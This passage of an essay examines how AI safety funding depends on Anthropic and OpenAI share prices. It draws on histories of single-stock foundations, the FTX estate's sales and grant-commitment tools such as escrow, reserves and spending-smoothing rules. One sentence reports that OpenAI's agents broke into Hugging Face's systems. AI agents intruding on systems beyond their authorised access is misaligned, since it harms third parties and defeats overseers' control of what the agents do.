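| Date | Anthropic's valuation | Stake still at 7.84% | Stake after dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $30 billion | $15–20 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $76 billion | $38–50 billion |
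| November 2026 | $1.4 trillion | $110 billion | $55–73 billion |

The estate therefore gave up at least $50 billion by selling, but hardly any of that came from a forced-sale discount. It had 16 months to prepare, many investors wanted the shares, and it had asked the court for flexibility over when to sell, according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*.

The estate did much worse with Solana, a cryptocurrency. It sold about two thirds of its tokens at $64 each when the market price was around $177, a discount of 64% (Rowe, 2024, *FTX just sold nearly $2 billion of SOL at a steep discount*). Many of the tokens were locked for years, so part of the discount compensated buyers for the wait. A charity that needs cash quickly can expect a result closer to the Anthropic sale if it owns a modest amount of a sought-after stock, and closer to the Solana sale if it owns a huge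 block that buyers can't resell.

### What hindsight gets wrong

The estate had reason to sell its Anthropic shares, even though their later price makes the sale look like a mistake. It was selling on behalf of people to whom FTX owed fixed amounts of money, because the court had set their claims in dollars at November 2022 prices. If the estate had kept the shares and Anthropic had failed, customers who had already waited more than a year might have lost part of their savings. A safety group that must pay staff next month is in a similar position, while a foundation that plans to give for 20 years can take more risk.

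The estate had also gained by waiting before it sold. A commenter on *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic* cited a valuation of $4.6 billion in June 2023, at which the stake was worth roughly what FTX had paid. Nine months later, the stake was worth more than twice as much. Nobody knew in 2023 or 2024 how far the price would later rise.

When customers wanted their deposits back in November 2022, FTX was short by roughly $8 billion to $9 billion. Even if the estate could have sold the Anthropic shares that week for what they had cost, they would have covered only about 6% of the gap. Some observers have used the later recovery to argue that FTX was never really insolvent. In *FTX Never Really Bankrupt*, Ayres and Donohue (2024) calculated that its assets could by then repay every creditor, but this does not change the shortfall in 2022. A less important problem is that they valued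 the Anthropic stake at about $2.5 billion, which is about $1 billion too high, apparently because it ignores dilution.

Remembering only FTX's successful investments can mislead donors who own lab shares. MEXC estimated in March 2026 that FTX's whole portfolio would have been worth $52.5 billion if the estate had kept it. The Anthropic stake accounted for $30.4 billion of that, more than everything else combined, and people rarely write about the FTX investments that became worthless. A charity that had kept a random one of FTX's other holdings in 2022 would probably have done much worse than one that had kept Anthropic shares.

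## What happened to foundations built on one stock

FTX's estate had to sell its Anthropic shares, but a foundation can usually choose whether to sell. Many large foundations began with shares in their founder's company and kept them for decades. Some lost most of their money within three years, and others became the richest charities in the world.

The table compares six funders. For funders with no stock named, the fall shown is in total assets, which grants also reduce.

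| Funder | Main asset | Share of its wealth | Fall | Giving afterwards | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packard Foundation | Hewlett-Packard and Agilent | Most | $13 billion to $4.8 billion in three years | Cut by more than half | $7.1 billion in 2014 |
| Starr Foundation | AIG | Large, but shrinking | AIG fell 97% in 2008 | $100–200 million a year more recently | $1.7 billion in 2024, against $6 billion in 2000 |
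| Ted Turner | Time Warner | Most | Stock fell over 80% by mid-2002 | Pledge paid years late | Pledge paid in full |
| JEHT Foundation | Donors' accounts with Bernard Madoff | Nearly all | Everything, within days | Stopped | None |
| Lilly Endowment | Eli Lilly | Most | About two thirds, 1998–2009 | Smaller for years | $106 billion in 2025 |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Novo Nordisk and a sister company | 82% | 38% in two years | Rose | None by late 2026 |

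### Packard and the technology crash

David Packard, co-founder of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP), left part of his estate to his family's foundation when he died in 1996. The boom in technology shares then made it one of the largest foundations in the United States, and it expanded its programmes accordingly.

HP had spun off its measuring-instruments business as Agilent, so the foundation owned two stocks instead of one. This gave it little protection when investors sold technology stocks in general. From their peaks in 2000 to their lows in 2002, HP's stock fell by more than 80% and Agilent's by more than 90%. A safety donor who swapped half of their Anthropic shares for Nvidia shares would also risk both falling together.

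The foundation's assets had roughly halved by the end of 2001, but it still gave about $450 million that year. Then it closed programmes, laid off many of its staff and planned to give about $200 million in 2003. Its grants fell by about 56% and its assets by about 63%, so grants fell by roughly 0.9% for each 1% fall in assets.

That is well above the 0.5 for Good Ventures in 2022, probably because Packard had less slack, as it was already giving away nearly 5% of its assets a year. The stocks Packard held also took much longer to recover than Meta's. In 2015 the foundation gave $307 million, still about a third less than in 2001, before adjusting for inflation.

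Owning so much of one company also drew the foundation into a dispute over how to run it. When HP proposed to buy its rival Compaq in 2001, the foundation owned about a tenth of HP and publicly opposed the deal, which shareholders narrowly approved. A foundation in that position can't easily sell during the dispute, because other investors would treat the sale as a judgment on the company.

### Starr's lawsuit and Turner's late payments

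Cornelius Vander Starr founded the insurance businesses that became American International Group (AIG), and his estate passed to the Starr Foundation after he died in 1968. In 2008 AIG lost so much on contracts insuring other firms' debts that the US government had to rescue it. The rescue kept AIG in business but left its shareholders with very little. The stock fell from about $58 at the start of the year to $1.57 at the end.

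The foundation had been selling AIG shares for some time before the crash, which must have greatly reduced its losses. It sued AIG in 2008, claiming it would have sold more if the company had been honest about its own losses. A New York appeals court dismissed the claim in 2010 because the foundation had kept the shares and could only speculate about what it would have gained by selling. So a charity that holds a stock because of misleading company statements may be unable to recover the loss.

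The foundation shrank from $6 billion to $1.7 billion partly because of its giving, not only because of bad investments. It has given away more than $3.8 billion since it began, and a foundation that spends generously is expected to shrink.

Ted Turner, who founded the news channel CNN, promised $1 billion to support the United Nations in 1997, a year after he sold his company to Time Warner for stock. He planned to pay $100 million a year for ten years. Time Warner then merged with the internet company AOL, and the combined company's stock collapsed. Turner lost most of his fortune, slowed his payments and finished them only in the mid-2010s.

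His pledge was for a fixed number of dollars, so the fall in the stock didn't reduce the total, but the delay made it worth less. If a donor pays $1 billion in equal instalments over 17 years instead of ten, the recipient gets $59 million a year instead of $100 million. At a 5% interest rate, that makes the pledge worth about 14% less. A safety group might lose more, because it may need the money before powerful AI arrives.

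The United Nations Foundation, which Turner set up to handle the gift, used the extra years to find other supporters. It had revenue of $115 million in 2019, after he had finished paying. A group with a single donor can survive that donor's losses if it starts raising money elsewhere while the donor is still paying.

### JEHT's grantees after Madoff

Police arrested the New York money manager Bernard Madoff on 11 December 2008. He had been running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier clients with later clients' money and inventing the investment returns. His clients' statements listed shares in many large companies, so a foundation could look well diversified while depending entirely on him.

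The JEHT Foundation gave more than $20 million a year, largely to criminal justice reform. It had no large endowment, so it relied on continuing gifts from its donors, Jeanne Levy-Church and Kenneth Levy-Church, whose money for the foundation came from funds that Madoff managed. Four days after Madoff's arrest, the foundation announced that it would close, and it did so at the end of January 2009.

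JEHT's closure mattered more because few other philanthropists supported the work it funded. It had paid for programmes to help prisoners return to ordinary life and for a review of old convictions in Dallas using DNA evidence. The Picower Foundation, which had reported assets of about $1 billion and supported some of the same legal and human rights groups, closed the same month. Both closed during a financial crisis, when other donors were losing money and state governments were cutting their budgets.

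Two of the remaining large funders, the Open Society Institute and Atlantic Philanthropies, offered emergency support. The campaign group MoveOn also asked its members to donate to four affected organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Brennan Center for Justice, and the two foundations matched the donations.

The rescue favoured well-known organisations. Human Rights Watch had many other donors and could appeal to millions of people, but a county prosecutor reviewing old cases could not. Several of the better-known grantees still exist, though that is weak evidence about the rest, because small projects that end leave few records. The field recovered and later attracted new donors, among them Good Ventures, but a donor arriving in 2014 came too late to help people who had lost their jobs in 2009.

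Outcomes varied more among Madoff's other victims, mostly because they had entrusted different shares of their money to him. The Lappin Foundation in Massachusetts, which sends Jewish teenagers to Israel, had most of its assets with Madoff and closed the day after his arrest, though it later reopened. The Carl and Ruth Shapiro Family Foundation lost about $145 million but had other money left and kept making grants.

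The Picower fortune also survived. The court-appointed trustee recovering money for Madoff's victims found that Jeffry Picower had withdrawn far more than he invested, and in 2010 his estate agreed to return $7.2 billion. His widow, Barbara, then used part of what remained to start a larger foundation, JPB. Its grants came too late to keep the old foundation's projects going through 2009.

### Foundations that sold over many years

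When the Ford Motor Company was still private, the Ford Foundation owned 88% of it in nonvoting shares. The foundation began to diversify in January 1956 by selling about 10 million shares to the public, which raised roughly $640 million. It sold the last of its Ford stock in 1974, 18 years later.

That year, the trustees decided to halve the yearly budget, because the foundation had been spending heavily and a severe slump had hit the entire stock market. Diversifying by selling the founder's shares removes the danger that one company's failure poses to a foundation, but it doesn't protect a foundation that spends too much in good years.

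The Wellcome Trust owned all of the drug company Wellcome under the will of the company's founder, Henry Wellcome. It sold about a quarter of the company on the stock market in 1986 and reduced its stake to around 40% in 1992. It sold the rest in 1995, when Glaxo took the company over. The trustees first had to ask a court for wider powers to invest the proceeds. The trust now has more than £35 billion and is one of the world's largest funders of medical research.

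Both foundations sold in stages, so no single bad price could ruin the result. If the Anthropic founders' foundations sold a tenth of their shares each year for ten years, they would get roughly the average price over the decade. They would still be badly exposed for the first few years, when most of their money would be in the company.

The wealth of the Annie E. Casey Foundation, which supports disadvantaged children, came from shares in United Parcel Service (UPS). The shares had no public market until November 1999. Before then, the company's board set the price every few months, and UPS itself was the usual buyer. UPS went public at $50 a share, about twice the last price the board had set. The foundation had assets of about $3 billion by the end of 2000.

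So the earlier value of Casey's private UPS shares was too low. UPS let existing holders sell their shares in three stages over 18 months, and the stock held up well throughout the technology crash. Casey's holdings were as concentrated as Packard's, but it avoided serious damage over the same three years because people kept sending parcels when investors lost interest in computer companies.

### Lilly and Novo in the same market

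The Lilly family started the Lilly Endowment in 1937 with $280,000 of stock in its drug company, Eli Lilly. Congress limited foundations' business holdings in 1969, and the endowment diversified somewhat, but most of its assets are still Lilly shares, which make up 9.8% of the company.

In 1998 the Lilly Endowment was the richest endowment in the world, with $15.4 billion. Lilly's stock then did badly for a decade, and by 2009 the endowment had about $5 billion. The decision to hold the stock would have looked like a failure then. Since then, Lilly's drugs for diabetes and obesity have made it one of the world's most valuable companies, and the endowment had $106 billion by 2025.

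The endowment's assets grew by an average of 7.4% a year from 1998 to 2025, after grants. An index of large US companies returned roughly 8.5% a year over the same period. If the endowment had moved everything into that index and paid out 5% annually, it would have ended with about $35 billion. By keeping its shares it ended with three times as much, but for more than half of that time it was worse off than if it had sold.

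Under the 5% payout rule, these swings in value changed how much the endowment had to pay out each year. The rule requires about $770 million a year on assets of $15.4 billion, only $250 million on $5 billion, and $5.3 billion on $106 billion, which is more than six times what the endowment spent in 2020. A group that needed support in 2009 got no benefit from the later gains, and the endowment now has to find good uses for far more money than it is used to giving.

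The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark made almost the same bet. It controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the rival drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, and a smaller company, Novonesis. *This week in charts* (Wu, 2026) reports that Novo's stock traded above $140 in June 2024, then collapsed as the company lost customers to Lilly's competing medicines and to pharmacies that mix their own versions. *Novo Nordisk (NYSE: NVO) Stock Slides On Dual Trial Cancellations* (Scott, 2026) puts the price at $46.60 by early September 2026, a fall of about two thirds.

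| End of year | Stakes in the two companies | Other investments | Grants paid that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 515 billion kroner | 182 billion | 4.8 billion |
| 2023 | 913 billion | 201 billion | 5.8 billion |
| 2024 | 831 billion | 229 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2025 | 456 billion | 238 billion | 7.7 billion |

The foundation was able to increase its grants while its main holdings lost half their value because it had never spent much of its paper wealth. In 2023 it paid out about 0.5% of its assets. Its chief executive said only about a fifth of them were available for philanthropy, because the foundation had to keep control of the two companies. Its other investments alone could cover 31 years of grants at the 2025 level.

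The Danish foundation is the closest case to the OpenAI Foundation, but it also receives dividends from a profitable business. OpenAI loses money, so its foundation would need a large reserve of cash or other investments to be equally safe.

Lilly and Novo are also a reason to be less sure about which AI lab will win. Both companies correctly predicted that obesity drugs would become an enormous market, but Novo still lost most of its value because Lilly's products sold better.

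### Why the Hershey Trust couldn't sell

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, gave most of his fortune to a trust that funded a school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. By 2002, more than half of the trust's assets were shares in the Hershey company, and the trust controlled about 77% of the company's votes. In July, news came out that the trustees wanted to sell the company to diversify the trust's assets. The stock rose by about a quarter, because buyers would have to pay extra for control.

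Employees and residents protested because they feared that a new owner would close factories. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to court to stop the sale. In most US states the attorney general supervises charities, but Fisher was also running for governor that autumn. A local judge temporarily blocked the sale in early September. Later that month the trustees rejected an offer of about $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley and called off the sale.

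The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that the intervention cost the trust roughly $850 million. They based this on how the share price moved, so the estimate counts the lost premium as a loss to the schoolchildren but does not account for jobs in the town. Pennsylvania's legislature sided with the town and passed a law that makes it harder for a charitable trust to sell control of a company without considering the local community.

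The trust doesn't seem to have suffered much from keeping its shares, though the trustees couldn't have known in 2002 how things would turn out. Its assets had reached $17.4 billion by 2021, and it still controls the company.

Most safety donors will never face opposition to selling their shares, since nobody protests when an engineer sells 10,000 Anthropic shares. The OpenAI Foundation might, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before OpenAI restructured in 2025, including some meant to keep the nonprofit in control. They would probably take an interest in any sale that threatened that control. The foundation could avoid much of the difficulty by selling shares that don't affect its control and by starting long before it needs the money.

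### Foundation giving in two downturns

US foundations as a group hardly reduced their giving in either of the big slumps of the 2000s. The figures below come from the Foundation Center, a research organisation that compiled data from foundations' tax returns.

| Year | Foundation assets | Foundation giving |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $486 billion | $27.6 billion |
| 2001 | $467 billion | $30.5 billion |
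| 2002 | $435 billion | $30.4 billion |
| 2007 | $682 billion | $44.4 billion |
| 2008 | $565 billion | $46.8 billion |
| 2009 | $590 billion | $45.8 billion |

Foundation assets fell by about 10% from 2000 to 2002, while giving rose by 10%. In 2008 assets fell by 17%, but giving dropped by only 2% the following year and stayed above its 2007 level. The S&P 500 lost 37% in 2008, so the immediate sensitivity of giving to the stock market was about 0.05, compared with the earlier estimate of 0.4 to 1.1 for AI safety's private funders.

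Total giving held steady partly because foundations had made multi-year commitments, based their budgets on average assets, and owned bonds as well as shares. Existing and new foundations also received many new gifts, which replaced some of the losses. AI safety can't expect many new gifts in a slump if the people who would make them own the same falling shares.

The totals also barely change when one foundation makes a large cut. Packard's planned grants for 2003 were about $250 million lower than its giving in 2001. The cut was a disaster for some conservation and family planning groups, but it equaled less than 1% of what US foundations gave. AI safety has so few large funders that a cut of this size would remove more than a tenth of the private money Manifund expected for 2026.

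### What the famous cases leave out

People write about the foundations above because something dramatic happened to them, so the ratio of winners to losers is not a reliable estimate of the odds. The richest ones are especially misleading, since a foundation that keeps one stock usually becomes one of the largest only if the stock has done extremely well.

Suppose 100 foundations each begin with $100 million of stock in a different company. Twenty years later, five have $5 billion each, 35 have $200 million each and 60 have $20 million each. If they had all diversified, each would have $300 million.

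| | If all keep their stock | If all diversify |
|---|---|---|
| Total money | $33.2 billion | $30 billion |
| Typical foundation | $20 million | $300 million |
| Foundations that did better than under the other choice | 5 | 95 |

A list of the largest foundations would contain only the five that kept their shares and profited, and their trustees could persuasively credit patience for their success. The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Bessembinder found in single-stock returns.

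The example also offers a reasonable argument for holding. If all 100 foundations keep their shares, they end up with more money in total, so a cause that received a little from each would be better off. But AI safety's donors mostly depend on the same few companies, so its funding depends on one or two outcomes instead of a hundred and could easily match the typical foundation's result rather than the average.

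Researchers could measure the real odds using public tax returns, where US private foundations have to list their investments. They would take every foundation that had more than half its assets in one stock in 2000, including those that later closed, and compare their grants over the next 20 years with those of similar foundations that had diversified. The study would miss people like Turner and the Anthropic founders, who keep the shares in their own names until they give.

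## How grants can be committed so that grantees survive a donor's losses

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's main holdings lost half their value in two years, but its grants rose. This suggests a compromise between selling AI shares early and holding them. The donor keeps the shares, and the chance of a large gain, but promises each safety group a fixed dollar amount.

The case for committing grants this way is that a donor can absorb a loss more easily than a grantee can. A donor whose fortune falls from $100 million to $30 million is still rich, but a research group whose income falls by the same 70% has to dismiss people it spent years finding, and it may not get them back when funding returns. However, the donor can only protect the group if they still have enough liquid assets after the fall.

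Grantmakers are discussing how likely such a fall is. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading labs are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter said that Claude had put the chance at 10%, and that they would have guessed higher if anything.

Some of the groups at risk check the labs' work. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Stan reported that Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and argued that outside scrutiny of the labs increasingly depends on the labs' valuations. The terms of the grants partly determine how strong that dependence is.

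### What a three-year promise is worth after a 70% fall

Suppose a donor promises three years of funding to an organisation that spends $3 million a year. The donor's shares lose 70% of their value after the first year and don't recover.

| What the donor does | Year 1 | Years 2 and 3 together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays everything in cash at the start | $9 million | nothing more due | $9 million |
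| Pays $3 million and puts $6 million of cash in escrow | $3 million | $6 million | $9 million |
| Pays yearly, cutting grants in line with the shares | $3 million | $1.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Delivers $9 million of shares, but only after the fall | nothing | $2.7 million | $2.7 million |

The organisation would also have received $9 million if the donor had given it the shares at the start and it had sold them immediately. The date of the sale matters more than whether the donor gives shares or cash.

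Anthropic has pledged both fixed dollar amounts and stock, whose value changes with the share price. Canelakes reported that the company pledged $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits through 2027. Its much larger stock commitments, together with its employees', were worth about $156 billion on 19 November and $144 billion two trading days later.

A donor who makes grants certain by paying them upfront gives up some possible gains. To pay everything at the start, the donor in the example has to sell an extra $6 million of shares. If the donor expected the shares to beat cash by 10% a year, they would give up about $930,000 of expected profit. If the shares doubled instead of falling, they would give up $6 million.

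The other tools have different costs, and some leave the loss with the grantee.

| Tool | Main cost | Who bears the donor's loss | What the grantee can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash up front | Lost gains and less control | Donor | It already owns the money |
| Escrow | Lost gains and fees | Donor | Payment once it meets the terms |
| Binding agreement | Little, unless the shares fall | Donor, while solvent | A claim for the unpaid dollars |
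| Grantee's reserves | Delayed work | Grantee | It already owns the money |
| Exit grant | Extra spending in a bad year | Donor and grantee | Nothing, unless the donor agreed to it earlier |
| Bridge funding | Another funder's cash | Bridge funder, or grantee if it is a loan | Whatever the bridge funder signed |
| Shared backstop | Cash that several funders keep idle | The other funders | Usually little beyond the pool's own rules |

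### Paying early without giving up oversight

The usual objection to paying up front is that the funder can't easily stop a project that goes badly. The expected cost of this can exceed the value of the protection. Suppose there is a 10% chance of the 70% fall, in which case an up-front grant would save the organisation from losing $4.2 million. The protection is then worth $420,000 on average. If there is also a 20% chance that the funder would want to stop the project after a year, and paying early could waste $6 million in that case, the average loss is $1.2 million. On these numbers, the funder should pay up front only if the chance of wanting to stop is below 7%.

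This calculation leaves out the harm from sudden layoffs. It also assumes the organisation would spend the money regardless, but a grant agreement can require it to return unspent funds if it abandons the project. A funder that knows an organisation well may also estimate its chance of failure at far below 20%.

In an escrow arrangement, the donor sells shares at the start and gives the cash to an independent agent, who pays the organisation $3 million a year if it meets agreed terms. This stops the donor from spending the money on something else and the organisation from spending it all at once. If the donor later goes bankrupt, creditors usually can't take money the organisation has earned under the agreement, unless the original transfer can be clawed back.

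A grant's conditions have to be about the grantee's work and simple enough for an outsider to judge, such as whether the grantee still employs a research team and has published its yearly report. A donor who can stop payment whenever they are "dissatisfied" may use that clause to stop paying after their shares fall.

A donor-advised fund can do a similar job more cheaply if it sells the shares and keeps the proceeds in cash. The money is then safe from a fall in the share price, but the grantee normally has no legal right to it, and the donor can recommend a different charity the following year.

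A long grant protects a grantee less than it seems to if the funder pays it in yearly instalments. In November 2026 the Ford Foundation said it would put at least half of its annual programme grant budget into general support lasting three to five years, according to Nonprofit Brief's *Ford Foundation Sets a 50% Floor for Multiyear General Operating Support* (2026). General support pays for the whole organisation rather than one project, so a group that loses another donor can move the money to payroll. Nonprofit Brief advises grantees to ask about payment dates as well as grant length, and to leave unsigned awards out of the budgets they rely on.

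The Ford Foundation is well placed to make multi-year commitments because it sold the last of its Ford Motor stock in 1974. A funder with most of its money in one AI company could commit for the same number of years, but its promise would be riskier unless it also set aside the cash.

### When a promise is as good as money

A binding agreement lets the donor keep the shares and gives the organisation a claim if the donor doesn't pay. How easily it could enforce that claim depends on contract law, but even a perfect contract is worth little if the donor has nothing left. The shares a donor needs today to cover a promise after a fall are:

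*shares needed = amount promised ÷ (1 − fall in the share price)*

To pay the remaining $6 million after a 70% fall, the donor needs $20 million of shares left after the first payment. A donor with only $10 million left would have $3 million after the fall and could pay at most half of what they owed. The same shares can't cover promises to several groups, so a donor who has promised $6 million to each of five groups needs $100 million of shares. Before hiring, a grantee can reasonably ask how much the donor holds in shares and how much they have promised in total.

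The organisation's accounts can make a promise look safer than it is. US accounting rules distinguish between conditional and unconditional promises. A promise is conditional if the agreement contains both of these:

- a barrier, such as raising matching funds or completing a stated number of safety tests
- a right for the donor to take the money back, or to be free of the promise, if the grantee doesn't overcome the barrier

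A requirement to send the donor a yearly report is normally too minor to be a barrier. A promise to pay only while the donor's shares trade above a certain price would normally be conditional.

A charity records an unconditional promise as income when the donor makes it, even if the money will arrive over several years, but records a conditional promise only once the condition is met or waived. A statement that a donor hopes to give doesn't count as a promise, so a charity couldn't record the Anthropic founders' revocable pledges as income.

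If the promise of $3 million a year for three years is unconditional, the organisation reports roughly $9 million of income in the first year. The exact figure is lower because accountants discount later payments; at 5%, it is about $8.6 million. After spending $3 million, the organisation appears to have almost $6 million left, but it may have no cash. It then reports large losses in the next two years, even if the donor pays on time. If the donor's shares collapse, the organisation has to write down the money it no longer expects to receive.

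A board member who looks only at net assets could therefore think an organisation with an empty bank account has two years of reserves. Cash on hand and the dates when more is due are much better guides to whether the organisation can survive a slump.

### Reserves and the work they delay

An organisation with its own savings doesn't have to depend on the donor's honesty or solvency. If the $3 million organisation has six months of spending in the bank, it can add $1.5 million to the $1.8 million it receives in years two and three. It can then spend $1.65 million a year, or 55% of its old budget, instead of 30%. To avoid any cut for two years, it would need $4.2 million in savings, or almost 17 months of spending.

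Few groups can save that much quickly. A group that saves 10% of its budget each year needs five years to build a six-month reserve, and it has to postpone the work that money could have funded. This delay is a serious objection for donors who share Kokotajlo's forecast, since money still in the bank when very capable AI arrives may be useless.

A group probably gives up less by holding a reserve than it might seem, because it remains free to spend the money. If AI starts advancing much faster, the group can spend the reserve within months. If AI disappoints investors and the donor's shares fall, the reserve keeps the team together, and the group probably has longer to finish its work. Reserves are hardest to justify for a new group that could use the money to hire its first good researcher, and make more sense for one that already employs 20.

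Athitakis (2026), in *Federal Cutbacks Hit Nonprofits Hard*, reported an Urban Institute finding that after recent cuts in US government funding, many nonprofits reduced staff and expenses while also borrowing and drawing on reserves. So reserves seem to make these reductions smaller or slower without preventing them.

### Exit grants and bridge funding

An exit grant is a last payment that gives an organisation time to find other donors or close in an orderly way. It doesn't have to cost more than the donor was going to pay anyway. In the example, the donor can still afford $900,000 in each of the last two years. If they pay the full $1.8 million at the start of the second year, the organisation can run at full strength for about seven months, or at half strength for more than a year, while it looks for money.

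Donors usually decide on exit grants after something has gone wrong, when they have the least money to spare. A donor could instead promise in the original agreement to pay six months of the grantee's budget if the donor withdraws, and keep that amount in cash.

Giving grantees more time doesn't always lead to new funding. Nonprofit Brief described an evaluation of an earlier Ford programme that gave organisations general support and money to strengthen themselves. Some grantees struggled to keep up the improvements after their first grant ended, especially without further money from Ford.

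Bridge funding from another donor who has cash suits a group whose own donor is waiting for a lockup to end. For example, a donor with savings could give the group $500,000 in January, and an Anthropic engineer could give $500,000 of shares to that donor's favourite charity in June. Both charities end up with the amount they would have had, but the group gets its money five months sooner. The donor with savings bears the risk that the shares fall or the engineer changes their mind.

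Bridge funding can't replace money that the donor has permanently lost. If another funder lends the organisation in the main example $2.1 million to get through the second year, the organisation enters the third year with the same shortfall and a debt. A recoverable grant is safer for the organisation, which repays it only if the expected gift arrives. If the gift doesn't arrive, the bridge funder takes the loss, so before making the grant it should ask whether the donor is waiting to sell shares or has become poorer.

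### Why shared backstops fail when everyone owns the same stock

Several funders can agree to support each other's grantees if one of them loses its money. This works well when their losses are independent. Suppose ten funders each support one organisation, each funder has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and rescuing an organisation costs $1.5 million. A pool of $4.5 million could pay for three rescues, which would be enough in almost 99% of years. If each organisation saved for itself, the ten would have to hold $15 million between them.

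If all ten funders own Anthropic shares, their separate 10% chances of failing may be a single 10% chance that they all fail together. If they did, the pool would have $4.5 million to meet $15 million of claims, so it could pay only 30% of each, even if it had kept all its money in cash. It would have less if it had held AI shares.

The federal cuts also hit many organisations together. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 69% of nonprofits reported losing public or private funding in 2025, and 46% of nonprofit leaders worried that their organisation might have to close or merge. According to the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Evolving Foundation Responses to a Sector in Crisis*, leaders of both foundations and nonprofits think foundations now have an even larger role in supporting the sector, but it is much easier to agree on this after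 the cuts than to set money aside before them.

A backstop fund for AI safety grantees would need funders whose wealth doesn't depend on AI. Such funders might reasonably refuse, because promising to rescue other donors' grantees gives those donors less reason to sell their own shares. The fund could reduce this problem by helping only groups whose donors had set aside at least a year of grants in cash.

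The right size for the pool depends on how much funding would still matter after a crash. One commenter on Chen's questions suggested that losing funding might not matter much, because money would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. This is a good reason for a backstop to protect experienced teams rather than replace every lost dollar. Losing those teams still seems important, because they would take years to rebuild if progress resumed.

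### Spending rules that smooth

A funder can also protect its grantees by changing its total giving slowly. Mork, Harang and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic spending and portfolio decisions with a soft social norm*, describe a common formula called the MIT-Tobin rule, which mixes last year's spending with a fixed percentage of current assets. With 70% of the weight on last year and a 5% target, it is:

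*this year's grants = 0.7 × last year's grants + 0.3 × 5% of assets*

Suppose a fund gives $5 million a year from $100 million of assets, and the assets then fall to $30 million. The first part of the formula gives $3.5 million and the second gives $450,000, so the fund spends $3.95 million. Without smoothing, it would spend $1.5 million. Many institutions put as much as 80% of the weight on last year's spending, which would raise the fund's spending to $4.3 million.

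This uses up the fund's assets faster. The $3.95 million is 13% of what remains. The table shows what happens if the investments earn nothing and prices never recover.

| Year after the fall | Grants with smoothing | Assets left | Grants without smoothing | Assets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.95 million | $26.1 million | $1.5 million | $28.5 million |
| 3 | $2.6 million | $20.3 million | $1.4 million | $25.7 million |
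| 5 | $1.7 million | $16.5 million | $1.2 million | $23.2 million |
| 9 | $0.95 million | $11.8 million | $1.0 million | $18.9 million |

From the ninth year, grantees receive less than they would have without smoothing. If the shares instead return to their old price after five years, the smoothed fund has $55 million and the unsmoothed fund has $77 million. The smoothed fund gave away $6.7 million more during the slump, but it ended up $22 million poorer because it had to sell more shares at low prices. It could have avoided most of those sales by keeping a few years of grants in cash.

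Mork and colleagues think these rules make too little allowance for the danger. They modelled a fund whose managers put a high priority on keeping spending above some minimum, such as the level a government budget relies on. In their model, the fund should usually cut spending by a larger percentage than it lost, because saving early makes spending less likely to fall below the minimum later. Smoothing spending helps mainly once it is already below that level.

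In simulations, a simple plan worked almost as well as the ideal one. The fund kept 29% of its money in shares and spent 2.1% of its assets each year, and the shortfall from the ideal plan was equivalent to losing 0.3% of its starting wealth. Under a more generous standard spending rule, the shortfall was equivalent to losing 21%, and smoothing that rule made no difference.

These results suit a fund meant to last forever, like Norway's oil fund, which inspired the study. A safety donor who expects to spend everything within ten years can accept a shrinking fund. But the model's strategy of cutting spending early could still be useful in grantmaking. A funder whose shares fall could immediately stop paying for expansion so that it can keep paying the core staff of the groups it already supports.

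A 5% spending target that suits a diversified endowment would probably empty a fund that holds one stock, whether or not the fund smooths its payouts. Mork and colleagues cite a proof by Dybvig and Qin (2021) that a fund which spends its full expected return will almost surely run out eventually. This happens because typical growth is lower than average growth, and the gap is especially wide for a single volatile stock.

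### Jaan Tallinn's ether pledge

Tallinn tried a different way to share the risk. In 2020 he made a public five-year pledge, and for 2021 to 2024 he tied it to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency:

*minimum grants for the year = 20,000 × the lowest ether price that year*

The minimum Tallinn had to give was about $14 million in 2021, $18 million in 2022, $24 million in 2023 and $42 million in 2024. He gave more than that, with grants of about $44 million in 2023 and $51 million in 2024.

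The formula is cautious because it uses the year's lowest price. At ether's peak in November 2021, 20,000 ether were worth more than $95 million. The price then fell by about 80% in seven months, but the minimum for 2022 was still higher than for 2021, because ether's lowest price in 2021 came in January, before most of the boom. Leaving tax aside, a donor who owns 20,000 ether can always keep such a promise, because selling them on any day of the year would raise at least the minimum.

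The formula protects the donor from promising too much, but grantees still receive less if the share price falls to a new low. They also don't know the final figure until 31 December, and during the year it can only go down. A donor could remove this uncertainty by using the previous year's lowest price, which is known on 1 January. The donor would then bear any further fall during the year and would need some cash in reserve.

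A very rich donor can afford to promise fixed dollar amounts instead. *Forbes* estimated Tallinn's fortune at over $20 billion after Anthropic's listing. Grants of $50 million a year would be 0.25% of $20 billion, or 2.5% of what remained if he lost nine tenths of it. He would need to sell enough shares beforehand to pay in cash, but he could absorb a fall in their price much more easily than his grantees could, so he has little need for a formula that passes the loss on to them.

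### What small donors can promise

An engineer with $800,000 of Anthropic stock can't guarantee a group's budget, because they may lose their job in the same slump that hits their shares. Nobody would expect them to pay a dozen salaries from their savings. But they can separate the money they are certain to give from the money they might give.

Suppose the engineer has 10,000 shares worth $82 each. Once the lockup allows it, they give 3,000 to a donor-advised fund, which sells them and keeps about $246,000 in cash. The engineer can then tell a safety group to expect $80,000 a year for three years, whatever happens to Anthropic. They can also promise the group the other 7,000 shares, but should describe them as shares rather than as $574,000.

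The group can put the $80,000 towards a salary. It should spend the uncertain money on things it can stop buying at short notice, such as computing time, travel and short contracts. If the shares fall by 70%, the group will have to run fewer experiments but can keep the person who designs them.
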